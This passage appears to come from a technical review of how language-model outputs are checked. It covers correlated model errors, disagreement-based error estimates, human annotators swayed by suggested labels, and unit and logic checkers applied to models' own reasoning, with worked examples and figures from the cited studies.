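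For the most critical software, acceptable failure rates are too low to measure. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't demonstrate independence at those rates, and that the arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

### Errors that language models share

Cost used to limit N-version programming, since five versions cost about five times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes renewed interest in the method now that language models can write extra versions cheaply. The same models could also supply extra sets of labels, but the value of those labels would depend on how often models make the same mistakes.

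In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using two large collections of multiple-choice answers. In one, which covered 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

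Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when one model's answers serve as the answer key for another. The judging model marks a wrong answer correct whenever it has made the same mistake, so it overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself. A second model that labels the first one's work could accept errors in the same way.

More recent measurements also find that models' errors overlap strongly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

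Copies of a single model add very little. If n forecasters have errors with correlation ρ, they are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model. At that correlation, ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a thousand are worth less than 1.5.

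Part of the overlap may come from the questions, since a hard question can mislead models that have nothing else in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of the models' share of it depend on assumptions about difficulty and on which models are compared. The source of the overlap matters more for explaining the errors than for deciding whether to trust a certificate. Knight and Leveson noted that what matters when their programs are in operation is whether they fail on the same input, whatever the reason.

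### What a disagreement proves

If two programs give different outputs for the same input and only one output can be right, at least one program is wrong. If the outputs match, both programs may be right or both may be wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, base a measurement on this asymmetry. They define a model's incoherence on a task as the chance that two programs it writes for the task disagree on a random input, and its error as the chance that a single such program gives the wrong output.

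Two outputs can differ only if at least one is wrong, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the two programs' error rates. Incoherence, the rate at which two sampled programs disagree, is therefore at most twice the error. If sampled programs disagree on 30% of inputs, the error must be at least 15%. Low incoherence sets no upper limit on the error, because a model that writes the same wrong program every time has zero incoherence.

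Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on two standard sets of short Python tasks, usually with ten programs per task and 1,000 inputs. They ranked the models by the share of tasks where the programs disagreed at all, and again by the share with any error against a reference solution. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.92 on one set and 0.94 on the other, so disagreement alone put the models in nearly the same order as checking against the reference solutions.

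Disagreement was less reliable on individual tasks. It revealed 69% of the tasks with errors in one set and 66% in the other, with no false alarms. Since about a third of the faulty tasks passed, the ten programs were roughly three times as likely to agree on a task without errors as on one with errors, a likelihood ratio of about 3. On tasks where all the programs agreed, the average error was still 19% in the first set and 5% in the second, down from 30% and 11% overall. Sampling more varied programs by raising GPT-4o's temperature from 0.2 to 1 increased detection on the first set from 54% to 81%.

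The remaining errors may be the hardest to remove. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues) studies wrong answers that a model repeats each time it gets the same question. Unlike other errors, these do not become much rarer in larger models. *Beyond Accuracy* (Min, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar limit for a model that alternates between writing a program from a description and writing a description from that program. The resulting chain can be perfectly consistent if the model preserves the same error at every step.

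Two attempts can even be more likely to agree on a wrong answer than on the correct one. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives a programming problem for which GPT-4o writes a correct solution 7% of the time and one particular wrong solution 23% of the time. Two independent attempts are both correct with probability 0.07², or about 0.5%, but both contain that error with probability 0.23², or about 5.3%. If two attempts agree, the chance that they are correct is therefore at most 8.5%. Choosing the most common answer would select the error. Some developers also use this method to reward models in training. Dai and colleagues try to make errors less correlated by having the model also solve a transformed problem that needs a different algorithm.

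The same problem can have more than one correct answer, so disagreement between answers does not prove an error. The task is to replace the question marks in a string with letters so that the letters of a target string appear in order in the result. If the string is "??" and the target is "a", both "aa" and "ab" are correct. Similarly, a unit conflict may come from the code, a label or, as with the geometric mean, a limit of the checker.

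### Consistent models and clinical mistakes

A developer might still prefer a model with consistent answers, expecting it to check its own work more dependably. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested this with ten models and 491 concepts. In each test, a model produces something with a required property and then judges whether its own output has that property. For example, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" is correct, and then answers the new question. The score is 0 if the two steps agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree.

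Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared these scores with how often the models repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Models with higher self-consistency made more of these mistakes, even after adjusting for their accuracy on medical exam questions. A 0.1 increase in the score was associated with about 12% higher odds of a mistake.

This is weaker evidence than the measurements of correlated errors. It comes from only ten models, and it does not show that consistency causes mistakes. Much of the association came from one test, which checks whether a model gives an answer with incomplete reasoning and then approves it. A tendency to say yes could also raise a model's consistency score without any better grasp of the concepts. The association held only between models. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes involving that concept, so a developer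 could not use the scores to identify which of the model's answers needed an outside check.

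## Experiments with human annotators

People can supply labels that don't share a model's errors, either by writing the labels themselves or by reviewing the model's. How much this helps depends on how often people label correctly and how they respond when shown an existing label.

### Labelling unfamiliar code

Ore and colleagues recruited programmers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Applicants had to label two variables correctly in a pretest. Of the 145 who passed, 71 took the main test. The researchers picked files at random from open-source robotics projects and looked for functions that combined several quantities or used compound units, stopping at 20 samples, which averaged 18 lines. In each sample they highlighted one variable and asked participants to choose its unit from 21 options: 19 units common in robotics code, "no units" and "other".

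Each participant answered ten questions. Some questions came with a correct suggestion, some with a wrong one and some with none. The researchers discarded 293 answers because they had accidentally left the questions unshuffled early on, and 417 answers remained.

Without a suggestion, participants chose the right unit in 71 of 138 answers, or 51%. Correct answers took 136 seconds on average and wrong ones 169 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants also explained each choice, and the table sorts the 138 unaided answers by the clue the participant gave.

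| Clue | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| variable names alone | 36 | 35 | 51% |
| names and arithmetic | 20 | 5 | 80% |
| comments in the code | 11 | 3 | 79% |
| no unit seemed to apply | 4 | 19 | 17% |
| unit seemed to depend on the input | 0 | 5 | 0% |

Half of the answers relied on variable names alone, a clue that some unit-checking tools also use, and half of those answers were wrong. Even an informative name wasn't always enough. Only one in six unaided participants found the unit of the variable `torque`, kilogram metres squared per second squared.

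Arithmetic worked much better, but labels that people derive from the code's arithmetic are of little use for checking it. Suppose r in the line `dist_meters = r * time_seconds` holds a runner's pace in seconds per metre, so the program should divide by r. An annotator who infers r's unit from the line will label it metres per second, and the faulty line will pass the check. Ore and colleagues measured whether people could find the right unit in existing code, but not whether their labels would expose mistakes in it.

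The 51% probably understates what trained developers could do, as Ore and colleagues acknowledge. Three quarters of the participants had less than a year's experience with robots or similar systems, and none had written the code they were labelling. However, participants with at least five years of programming experience scored only slightly higher than the others (56% against 50%), a difference that could be due to chance. Only three people had five years of robotics experience, so the study can't show how well specialists would do.

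An independent annotator who is unfamiliar with the code is less likely to share its author's misunderstandings, but also knows less about what the author intended.

### Annotators who knew the bug

Gao, Bird and Barr (2017), in *To Type or Not to Type*, tested whether type annotations added by people would expose real bugs. They sampled 400 bugs that developers had already fixed in public projects written in JavaScript, which has no type annotations. For each bug, they restored the code from just before the fix, added annotations and ran two type checkers, Facebook's Flow and Microsoft's TypeScript. Each checker detected 60 of the bugs (15%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.5% to 18.5%), and together they detected 63.

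The annotators read the bug report and the fix before adding any type annotations. They then annotated the code around the lines that the fix had changed, until one of the two type checkers reported an error or they concluded that neither would. Gao and colleagues illustrate the method with a function called `addNumbers`, which receives the number 3 and the text "0". JavaScript joins them into "30". The fix replaces the text with the number 0, from which the annotators can infer that both inputs should be numbers. Once they add that annotation, the checkers reject the original call.

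An annotator could trigger an error message for any bug by writing false labels, such as declaring that the sum of two numbers is a true-or-false value. Gao and colleagues therefore required labels that would also fit a correct version of the program. They could only aim for this because no fully labelled correct version existed.

The fix gave the annotators independent information about the correct labels that the programmer who wrote the bug did not have. In one project, the fix handled the case where a variable named `initialClass` is null, JavaScript's marker for a missing value, so the annotators labelled the variable as possibly null. A programmer who had overlooked that case might well have labelled it as ordinary text. The 15% is therefore an optimistic estimate of what a checker would catch if the same programmer wrote both the bug and the labels.

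Gao and colleagues argue that their figure greatly understates the value of type checking. Most of the bugs in their sample had survived testing and review, while type checkers also catch many mistakes before a programmer shares the code. That is a good reason to expect type checkers to detect more bugs during development, but the annotators still had the advantage of having seen the fix.

The checkers would still detect some bugs if the program's author also wrote the annotations. Both can report the use of an undefined variable without any annotations. For some bugs that involved outside libraries, the annotators reused type descriptions from DefinitelyTyped, a public collection that TypeScript users maintain. Those descriptions would still be independent of the program's author.

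More precise annotations also helped. Of the 60 bugs TypeScript could detect, 22 became detectable only after version 2.0 let annotations distinguish values that may be missing from values that can't be. But in 78% of the bugs that neither checker could detect, the program didn't do what it was supposed to do, which ordinary types rarely describe.

### The effect of a suggestion

A person who reviews a model's labels sees the model's answer before forming their own. The other two conditions in Ore and colleagues' experiment show how much that can matter, even though each suggestion carried the warning "Might not be correct". The researchers grouped the questions by how many people answered them correctly without help. Most questions had only about six answers in each condition, so the rows for the three groups give rough estimates.

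| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy | 89% | 82% | 36% |
| medium | 51% | 77% | 28% |
| hard | 17% | 50% | 23% |
| all | 51% | 73% | 28% |

Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy most on the easy questions, which people could usually answer on their own. Of the 98 wrong answers that followed a wrong suggestion, 30 repeated it. Wrong suggestions may also have made people who rejected them less accurate, though the data don't show why. Only 39 of the 107 answers that didn't repeat the suggestion were right (36%), compared with 51% of answers from people who saw no suggestion.

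Ore and colleagues advise toolmakers to suggest a label only when they are more than 50% confident in it, because a wrong suggestion hurts about as much as a correct one helps. Their figures also imply that review can make good labels worse. Suppose a model writes 1,000 labels, of which 900 are correct, and reviewers behave like the participants in this study. They would end up with wrong labels for about 247 of the 900 and fix about 28 of the other 100, leaving about 681 correct labels instead of 900. Real reviewers would probably accept more labels from a model they knew to be reliable, including more of its errors.

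Offering several suggestions may avoid some of the harm. Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum extended the experiment to 97 developers in *An Empirical Study on Type Annotations* (2021). Unaided accuracy was again 51%, and a single suggestion again had a strong effect, raising accuracy when it was correct and lowering it when it was incorrect. Showing three suggestions kept the benefit without the harm, and suggestions did not slow developers down. A reviewer who sees three candidates has to choose among them rather than simply approve or reject one label.

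Both results may understate the risk from a model's mistakes. In the 2018 study, the researchers drew the wrong suggestions at random from the menu, so a participant labelling a distance might have seen lux, a unit of illumination. A model's wrong label is more likely to fit the variable's name and the surrounding code.

Research on program repair gives a better idea of what plausible errors do. Repair tools propose changes to faulty code and keep those that pass the program's tests, but some of these changes don't fix the bug. In *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024) gave 40 computer science students four debugging tasks each, using nine real bugs from Java projects. For each task, a student saw either the tests alone or the tests and a suggested repair that passed all of them. The students didn't know whether a suggestion was correct.

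When the suggestion was correct, 93.3% of students submitted a correct repair. When it was deceptive, 67.5% submitted a repair that passed the tests but was still wrong. Deceptive suggestions lowered the odds of success by 65% compared with having only the tests, although correct suggestions helped far more than deceptive ones hurt. The students rated the deceptive suggestions lower in quality, but most still submitted a faulty repair. Eladawy and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience helped people recognise deceptive suggestions.

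Taking more time isn't a reliable defence either. In an experiment with 20 participants and 160 repair tasks, *Program Repair* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) found that people spent longer on incorrect tool-generated repairs but were still easily misled.

### Approving labels that a model wrote

A reviewer can catch a false label only by noticing it. In *Do Developers Read Type Information?*, Flint, Dyer and Sharif (2026) used an eye tracker to see where people look in TypeScript code. They recruited 26 people, mostly undergraduates, and got usable recordings from 22. Each participant summarised four pieces of code and looked for bugs in four others, some with type annotations and some without.

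Participants seldom looked at the lines where annotations can appear, rarely went back to them, and didn't look more often when the annotations were there. Their summaries were correct equally often with and without annotations (28 of 44 in each case). Yet 23 participants said that annotations help them understand code.

The eye tracker could have missed quick glances and anything people read in their peripheral vision, and professionals may read differently from students. Flint and colleagues also didn't ask anyone to check the annotations. A reviewer given that task would presumably look at them, but someone asked to approve a whole program might concentrate on the code and skip its labels. A developer who relies on human approval should therefore ask for a separate judgment on each important label, or use a design that directs reviewers to the doubtful ones.

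Reading a label closely doesn't guarantee a good judgment. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to review specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The specifications were written in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold during stated periods. Participants had to say whether every plan that obeyed a specification would win the game, whether some plan that obeyed it could lose, or whether no plan could obey it.

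Participants were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three answers. They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss, which Siu and colleagues attribute to a bias towards affirming what they saw. Approval from such reviewers is weak evidence that a specification is valid, because they often approve faulty ones too.

Rewriting the formulas as English text or decision trees made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were especially prone to overconfidence. Overall, participants were almost as confident when wrong as when right, so asking them how sure they were would not have identified the bad approvals.

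Review can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 online workers assign themes to quotations from community conversations, such as discussions of vaccine decisions. Some workers saw labels suggested by a language model and others worked unaided. The suggestions didn't save time, but they made workers more confident, and workers adopted enough of them to change the overall distribution of labels.

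Schroeder and colleagues then used the workers' majority choices as the answer key for the model. The model scored significantly higher against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions than against labels from unaided workers. Many quotations had more than one plausible theme, so the workers who followed the model weren't necessarily wrong. But their labels were no longer independent of the model, so the higher score partly measured its agreement with itself.

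## Experiments in which a model labels its own reasoning

In some experiments, a language model solves a problem and labels the steps of its own solution, with no human annotator, and software then checks whether the labels are consistent with each other. Solutions that pass are usually correct more often than solutions that fail. The labels' contribution is harder to determine, because most of these experiments test several things at once and some solutions fail only because the model mislabeled sound reasoning.

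### Arithmetic with units

In *Typed Chain-of-Thought*, Perrier (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-5 solve school mathematics problems in a form that software can check. The problems came from GSM8K, a standard collection of word problems. The method has four steps.

1. The model writes a short program that lists the numbers in the problem, a unit for each number, the operations and the answer. The units include dollars and a general unit called "count".
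2. A checker builds a graph that links each operation to its inputs and its result. It tests whether each operation has the right kind of inputs and whether the units obey the rules, which forbid adding dollars to counts, for example.
3. A gate accepts or rejects the program. The relaxed gate requires a path from the numbers in the problem to the answer, and valid inputs for at least 30% of the steps. The strict gate raises the 30% to 80%, requires valid units in at least 80% of the operations, and also requires the numbers to be consistent.
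4. The model writes several programs for each problem, and the system returns the most common answer among the accepted ones. If the gate rejects them all, the system gives no answer.

Perrier bases the method on the Curry–Howard correspondence, a result in logic that treats programs as proofs and types as the statements they prove. A program therefore proves only what its type expresses. A type in a proof assistant can express a whole theorem, but in Perrier's system the type of addition specifies only that adding two numbers gives a number, and the label on the final answer adds at most that this number is in dollars.

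Perrier tested the method on 199 problems. The number of right answers in the table follows from the reported percentages.

| Method | Problems answered | Right answers | Accuracy over all 199 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 199 | 39 | 19.6% |
| Relaxed gate | 140 | 139 | 69.8% |
| Strict gate | 112 | 108 | 54.3% |

The gain of 50 percentage points over the first row is weak evidence about the effect of labels. The model answered without written steps in that row, so writing out the steps could account for much of the difference. A fairer comparison would have the model write the same steps without units.

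The strict gate scored lower than the relaxed gate mainly because it left 87 problems unanswered. It also didn't make the remaining answers more reliable. The system was right on 108 of the 112 problems it answered under the strict gate (96%) and on 139 of the 140 it answered under the relaxed gate (99%).

Perrier also reports how many individual programs, or runs, each gate accepted. These counts give the likelihood ratio of a pass.

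| Gate | Right runs accepted | Wrong runs accepted | Right runs rejected | Wrong runs rejected | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 511 | 75 | 251 | 363 | 3.9 |
| Strict | 471 | 43 | 291 | 395 | 6.3 |

A pass was therefore evidence that a run was correct, but the relaxed gate also rejected 33% of correct runs and the strict gate rejected 38%.

Subtracting the second row from the first shows that the strict gate removed 72 more runs than the relaxed gate, of which 32 were wrong and 40 were right. Although it removed more right runs than wrong ones, the accuracy of accepted runs rose from 87.2% to 91.6% because wrong runs had been a small minority. Among runs that had passed the relaxed gate, 92% of the right ones and 57% of the wrong ones passed the strict gate, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6.

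Even that ratio can't be attributed to the unit test alone, because the strict gate also adds a consistency test and a higher threshold for valid inputs, and Perrier doesn't break down the 72 runs by the test they failed. When Perrier varied the unit threshold within the strict gate, tighter thresholds made accepted runs more accurate but left more problems unanswered. The unit test therefore seems to be informative, but its share of the improvement is unknown. Perrier also found that accuracy fell from 69.8% to 41.2% without type checking, but that comparison used the relaxed gate, which has no unit requirement, so it doesn't measure the effect of units.

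The run counts also call for some caution because they total 1,200, while 199 problems with three samples each would give 597. The 586 runs that passed the relaxed gate came from 140 problems, which is more than four runs per problem rather than three.

### A correct answer with a wrong label

Two worked examples in Perrier's paper show what the unit test does. In one, the problem asks for the total number of fruit on a raspberry bush with 6 clusters of 20 fruit and 67 scattered fruit. The model labels all three numbers as counts, multiplies 6 by 20 and adds 67, which gives the correct answer of 187.

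Under Perrier's rules, a count times a count is a count, so the program passes, but so would any other combination of additions and multiplications of the three numbers. A model that calculated 6 × (20 + 67) = 522, or 6 + 20 + 67 = 93, would get the same certificate. Finer labels would reveal both mistakes, but the model would have to choose those labels itself. If 6 is in clusters, 20 in fruit per cluster and 67 in fruit, both wrong formulas add quantities in different units, while the correct one adds two amounts of fruit.

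In the other example, Joseph spent $500 in May and $60 less in June. The model calculates 500 − 60 = 440 and 500 + 440 = 940, the correct total, but it labels the 500 as dollars and the 60 as a count. The checker flags subtracting a count from dollars as an error, so only one of the two operations has valid units. The relaxed gate accepts the program and the strict gate rejects it.

The subtraction was correct, and the 60 in the problem is an amount of money, so the check raised a false alarm about the reasoning when only the label was wrong. Perrier, however, describes the case as a right answer reached through an invalid operation. Perrier added the unit test late in the project after seeing right answers that seemed to depend on such operations. Some of those may also have been sound calculations with a wrong label.

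The rules can cause false alarms even when every label is true. They forbid division by dollars, so the checker would flag dividing $20 by $5 to find how many $5 tickets someone can buy. The strict gate requires valid units in only 80% of operations, so a program with five operations can pass with one real unit error.

Certifying the program doesn't always certify the reasoning that a reader sees. Perrier compared the programs with the model's reasoning in ordinary language. They matched fully in 43% of cases, matched partly in 38%, and differed significantly in structure in 19%.

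### Assertions that stop correct programs

*VerityMath* (Toh, Puduppully and Chen, 2024) measured how much harm false alarms can do. It used small models from 2023, so the scores are now of historical interest, but its error analysis separates labeling errors from calculation errors more directly than Perrier's results do.

The experiments began with mistakes that checking units should catch. In one problem, a customer buys two shirts at $30 each with a 40% discount. A model subtracted the discount on one shirt from the price of both, which gives $48 instead of $36. If the price is labelled in dollars per shirt, the discount has the same unit, and the checker rejects a program that subtracts it from a total in dollars. But the mistake would pass if the model labelled the price in dollars and the 2 as a unitless number.

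To create training examples, Toh and colleagues had two versions of GPT-4 write programs that track the unit of every quantity. After each operation, an assertion stops the program if the units don't match. The researchers kept a program only if it gave the right answer, which left programs for 4,480 of 7,473 problems. They trained three models on these programs and compared them with the same models trained on 6,877 programs without units.

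| Model | All problems, without units | All problems, with units | Several units, without labels | Several units, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 55.4% | 46.2% | 51.2% | 38.7% |
| Code Llama | 63.1% | 54.2% | 59.8% | 48.6% |
| Mistral | 70.4% | 68.2% | 68.1% | 63.7% |

All three models did worse with units, though Mistral, the best of them, did only slightly worse. The losses were larger on problems with several units, where the labels should have helped most. That comparison is approximate because GPT-3.5 sorted the problems by number of units and agreed with one of the researchers on only 75 of 100 test cases.

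Toh and colleagues then deleted the units and assertions from Mistral's programs that had stopped at an assertion, and ran the programs again. On 2.3% of problems with one unit and 8.0% of problems with several, the program now gave the right answer. In these cases the calculation had been correct, and a wrong label or assertion had stopped the program.

These percentages amount to about 62 of the 1,319 test problems. If the researchers had ignored the assertions, Mistral's score would have risen from 68.2% to about 73%, above the 70.4% it reached without units. Writing the units therefore doesn't seem to have harmed Mistral's calculations. Mistral lost accuracy because the program relied on incorrect labels.

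However, a program that stopped counted as a wrong answer, and the model didn't get another attempt. A failed assertion could therefore change the score only by stopping a program that would have given the right answer. The models with units also had fewer training examples, and Toh and colleagues expected more examples to improve them. They list a score of 92% for GPT-4 on the same problems, which suggests how weak the 19.6% baseline in Perrier's later experiment was.

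### Right units on the wrong variable

A model can't relabel $60 as a count if something else sets the units of the inputs. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) partly achieves this with a second, small model, Llama 3 8B, which first reads the question and records every known quantity with its value and unit. In validation tests, it recorded all of them correctly 95.2% of the time. A model that specialises in mathematics then solves the problem one operation at a time, giving the number and unit of each result. A verifier repeats each operation and rejects the step if the number or unit differs from its own result.

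The units of the inputs could also come from a source that doesn't depend on any model's judgment. *AI Buckingham* (2026), for instance, describes a system that compares a model's unit labels with retrieved records.

A program can have correct units and still contain mistakes, as the energy program showed. Zi and colleagues focus on two kinds of faulty step that still pass. One uses the right variable in the wrong formula, and the other uses the right formula with the wrong variable, such as a starting speed in place of a final one.

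Zi and colleagues produced such errors on a large scale by having GPT-5.2 alter correct steps, suggesting a different formula or a different variable with the same unit. Software then recalculated the result so that the faulty step would pass the verifier. They used 140,000 of these steps to train a scorer, a separate model that estimates whether a step that passed is appropriate to the problem.

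The verifier still caught errors that the scorer missed. On a benchmark for finding mistakes in mathematical reasoning, adding the verifier to the scorer raised the average score from 68.8 to 74.2. When the system chose among eight answers to each problem, the verifier raised average accuracy from 47.8% to 51.5%. The verifier checks format, arithmetic and units together, so these gains don't show how much the unit check contributed.

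Zi and colleagues also compared their system with a model that wrote ordinary Python programs, on 100 problems that took more than four steps. The Python programs ran without an error message but followed faulty logic in 21% of cases, compared with 5% for the full system. The trained scorer also contributed to the lower rate, so unit checking alone doesn't explain the difference.

### Reasoning translated into logic

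Units apply only to quantities. For other kinds of reasoning, a model can label each step with a logical formula that records the claim made in that step. Software can then test whether each formula follows from the earlier ones. This leaves open who checks the formulas themselves, as it does when a model writes formal specifications for its own code.

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind, *VERICOT*, and ran it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One of their examples asks whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with a parent, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The reasoning includes the step "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023", which the model translates into a formula. A solver, a program that tests what follows from a set of formulas, finds that the step doesn't follow from the year of birth alone. The model then supplies the missing premise that a person's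 age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. With that premise, the solver confirms that the step follows.

If no premise can fill the gap, the system reports the step as unsupported. It also reports steps that contradict earlier ones and steps the model can't translate.

The certificate depends heavily on the premises. For the step that states Charlie's year of birth and home, the model supplies a premise identical to the step, so the solver confirms only that the step follows from itself. The step is right only because the question gives those facts.

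A false premise can support a false step in the same way. Feng and colleagues say that the system would report a contradiction if the model had written that Charlie is at most 15. But the premise about ages sets only an upper limit of 18, which doesn't contradict a limit of 15. The solver would instead find that the step lacks support, and the model could then make it pass by adding the false premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth minus three. This is the logical counterpart of labelling the constant 0.5 as metres per second.

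Feng and colleagues test premises in two ways. The solver discards any premise that contradicts what the system has already accepted. This wouldn't remove the false rule about ages, or the claim that the sky is purple, the researchers' own example of a premise nobody should accept, so they also ask a language model to judge each premise. If the premise is supposed to come from a document, the model sees the document and decides whether it supports the premise. If the premise is supposed to be common sense, the model decides whether it is acceptable in context.

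The judge approved 87% to 96% of the premises from documents, depending on the benchmark, and 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises. These figures come from a model judging premises that a model wrote, so they don't show how many premises are true.

The researchers tested the system on logic puzzles (ProofWriter), questions about tax law (SARA) and biomedical questions (BioASQ). The likelihood ratios can be calculated from the accuracy before and after filtering.

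| Benchmark | Accuracy of all answers | Share of solutions that passed | Accuracy of passing answers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% | 5.1 |
| SARA | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% | 1.7 |
| BioASQ | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% | 1.2 |

Passing answers were more accurate on all three benchmarks, but on the biomedical questions a pass was very weak evidence that the answer was correct. One likely reason is that biomedical questions need more interpretation and background knowledge, while the logic puzzles state all their facts and rules in short sentences, which leaves the model little room to invent or misread a premise. When Feng and colleagues turned off premise generation, only 0.6% to 3.3% of solutions passed, so nearly all the certificates relied on premises that the model had added.

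Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the system proves only that the translated reasoning follows from the translated premises. It can't guarantee that the translation is faithful or that the premises are correct.

### Valid steps and contradictory premises

A more recent experiment shows that the validity of single steps can reveal little about an answer. Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, gave five language models logic problems in which a conclusion is true, false or uncertain given some premises. Each model wrote a series of steps, cited the support for each one and gave a verdict. The model then translated each step and its cited support into formulas, and a theorem prover tested whether the step followed from that support.

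On the three benchmarks with all three possible verdicts, 93% of the steps passed. The models were more accurate when all their steps passed than when only some did.

| Benchmark | Accuracy when some steps passed | Accuracy when all steps passed |
|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 78.5% | 87.4% |
| ProofWriter | 65.5% | 91.3% |
| ProverQA | 57.1% | 65.3% |

On ProverQA, which has the longest chains of reasoning, more than a third of the answers were wrong even when every step had passed. The models seldom made invalid inferences. More often they took a few valid steps, stopped too early and declared the answer uncertain. All the steps passed in 71% of the cases where a model wrongly declared the answer uncertain, and in 75% of those where it correctly answered true or false. Checking the steps hardly distinguished these cases because it can't detect a missing step.

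The failed steps weren't always bad reasoning either. In one problem, a model concluded from a rule about restaurants that a highly rated Subway would appear in Yelp's recommendations. The prover rejected the step because the model had assumed, as any reader would, that Subway is a restaurant, and that fact wasn't among the premises.

Canoğlu and Qara also used the prover to repair answers. When a model's verdict was "uncertain", the prover tried to prove the conclusion from the original premises and the steps that had passed. If that failed, it tried to prove the opposite. This changed 378 verdicts, and 326 of the new verdicts were right and 52 were wrong.

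In 41 of the 52 wrong cases, the translated premises contradicted one another. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so the prover could prove whichever conclusion it tried first. In one problem, the premises included that people who either think outside the box or bring joy to adults can express themselves, and that a woman named Michelle cannot. The benchmark's "either ... or" means exactly one of the two, but GPT-5 Nano translated it as "at least one". Other premises imply that Michelle thinks outside the box, so under that translation she both can and cannot express herself. The prover then derived that Michelle is creative, although the correct answer was that she isn't.

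Contradictory formulas also produced 28 correct changes, but only because "true" happened to be the right answer. In all, 69 of the 378 proofs would have succeeded for any conclusion, because the prover checked whether the conclusion followed from the premises but not whether the premises were consistent. Checking consistency first would have blocked these proofs. On ProverQA, this would have raised the accuracy of the changed verdicts from 78.4% to 96.4%, but lowered the system's overall accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, because it would also have removed the changes that were correct by chance.

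### Finding out whether the label or the reasoning is wrong

When a step fails, the fault may lie in the reasoning, as with the shirt discount, or in the label, as with Joseph's $60. *SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) translates each step twice to try to tell the two apart. One translation follows the original wording, and the other first restates the step more strictly to bring out hidden assumptions. The system attributes the failure to the translation if the two translations differ widely, or if the failure disappears after a small rewrite that still fits the text.

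The share of translations that passed rose from 53.4% before this audit to 81.4% after repeated rounds of correction. Most of the corrected errors were syntax errors in the formulas, which a program can detect without analyzing what the step means.

The same model writes both translations, so it can misread a sentence the same way twice. The system also accepts a chain of reasoning if every step passes in at least one approved translation. Translating twice therefore reduces false alarms but gives faulty reasoning a second chance to pass. On 240 hand-checked solutions, the system scored 70.7 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. This was better than the alternatives Cui and colleagues tested, including asking a language model to judge the reasoning directly.

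### Why filtering on faulty labels can still help

Supporters of these methods can accept that models often write wrong labels and still defend the filter, because a random label error is unlikely to be one that hides a mistake in the formula. In the program `v = d * t`, if the other labels are true, the label on t has to be "per second" to hide the mistake. Most other wrong labels would cause a conflict. Random errors therefore lead mainly to false alarms, which do little harm if the model can write another solution.

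Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions, 800 right and 200 wrong, and true labels would expose the mistake in half of the wrong ones. Suppose also that the model mislabels something in a random 30% of all solutions, and that these errors always cause a conflict. The filter then accepts 560 right solutions. It rejects the 100 wrong solutions with an exposed mistake and accepts 70 of the other 100. The share of wrong solutions falls from 20% to 11.1%, even though the labels are often false.

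The filter works even better if the model makes more label errors when its reasoning is confused. It doesn't help if the model chooses labels that fit its formula whenever the formula is wrong.

| Label errors | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Share of accepted work that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, in 30% of all solutions | 560 | 70 | 11.1% |
| In 30% of right and 60% of wrong solutions | 560 | 40 | 6.7% |
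| Random in 30%, but true labels never expose a mistake because the model fits them to the formula | 560 | 140 | 20% |

The experiments support this defence. Perrier's accepted runs were right far more often than the rejected ones, even though the model wrote all the labels. Canoğlu and Qara tested the filter more directly by letting the prover use every step a model had proposed, including those that had failed. Harmful changes to the verdicts rose from 19 to 89, and 72 of the 89 involved at least one rejected step. The damage was greatest for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the model whose steps failed most often. This is expected if the defence is right, since a filter has more to remove when errors are frequent.

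The check also flagged most of the models' confident mistakes on the three harder benchmarks. The models wrongly answered "true" or "false" 83 times, and in 58 of those cases the link between the steps and the conclusion had failed the check or was missing. Canoğlu and Qara's system did not act on these warnings because it never overrides a confident answer.

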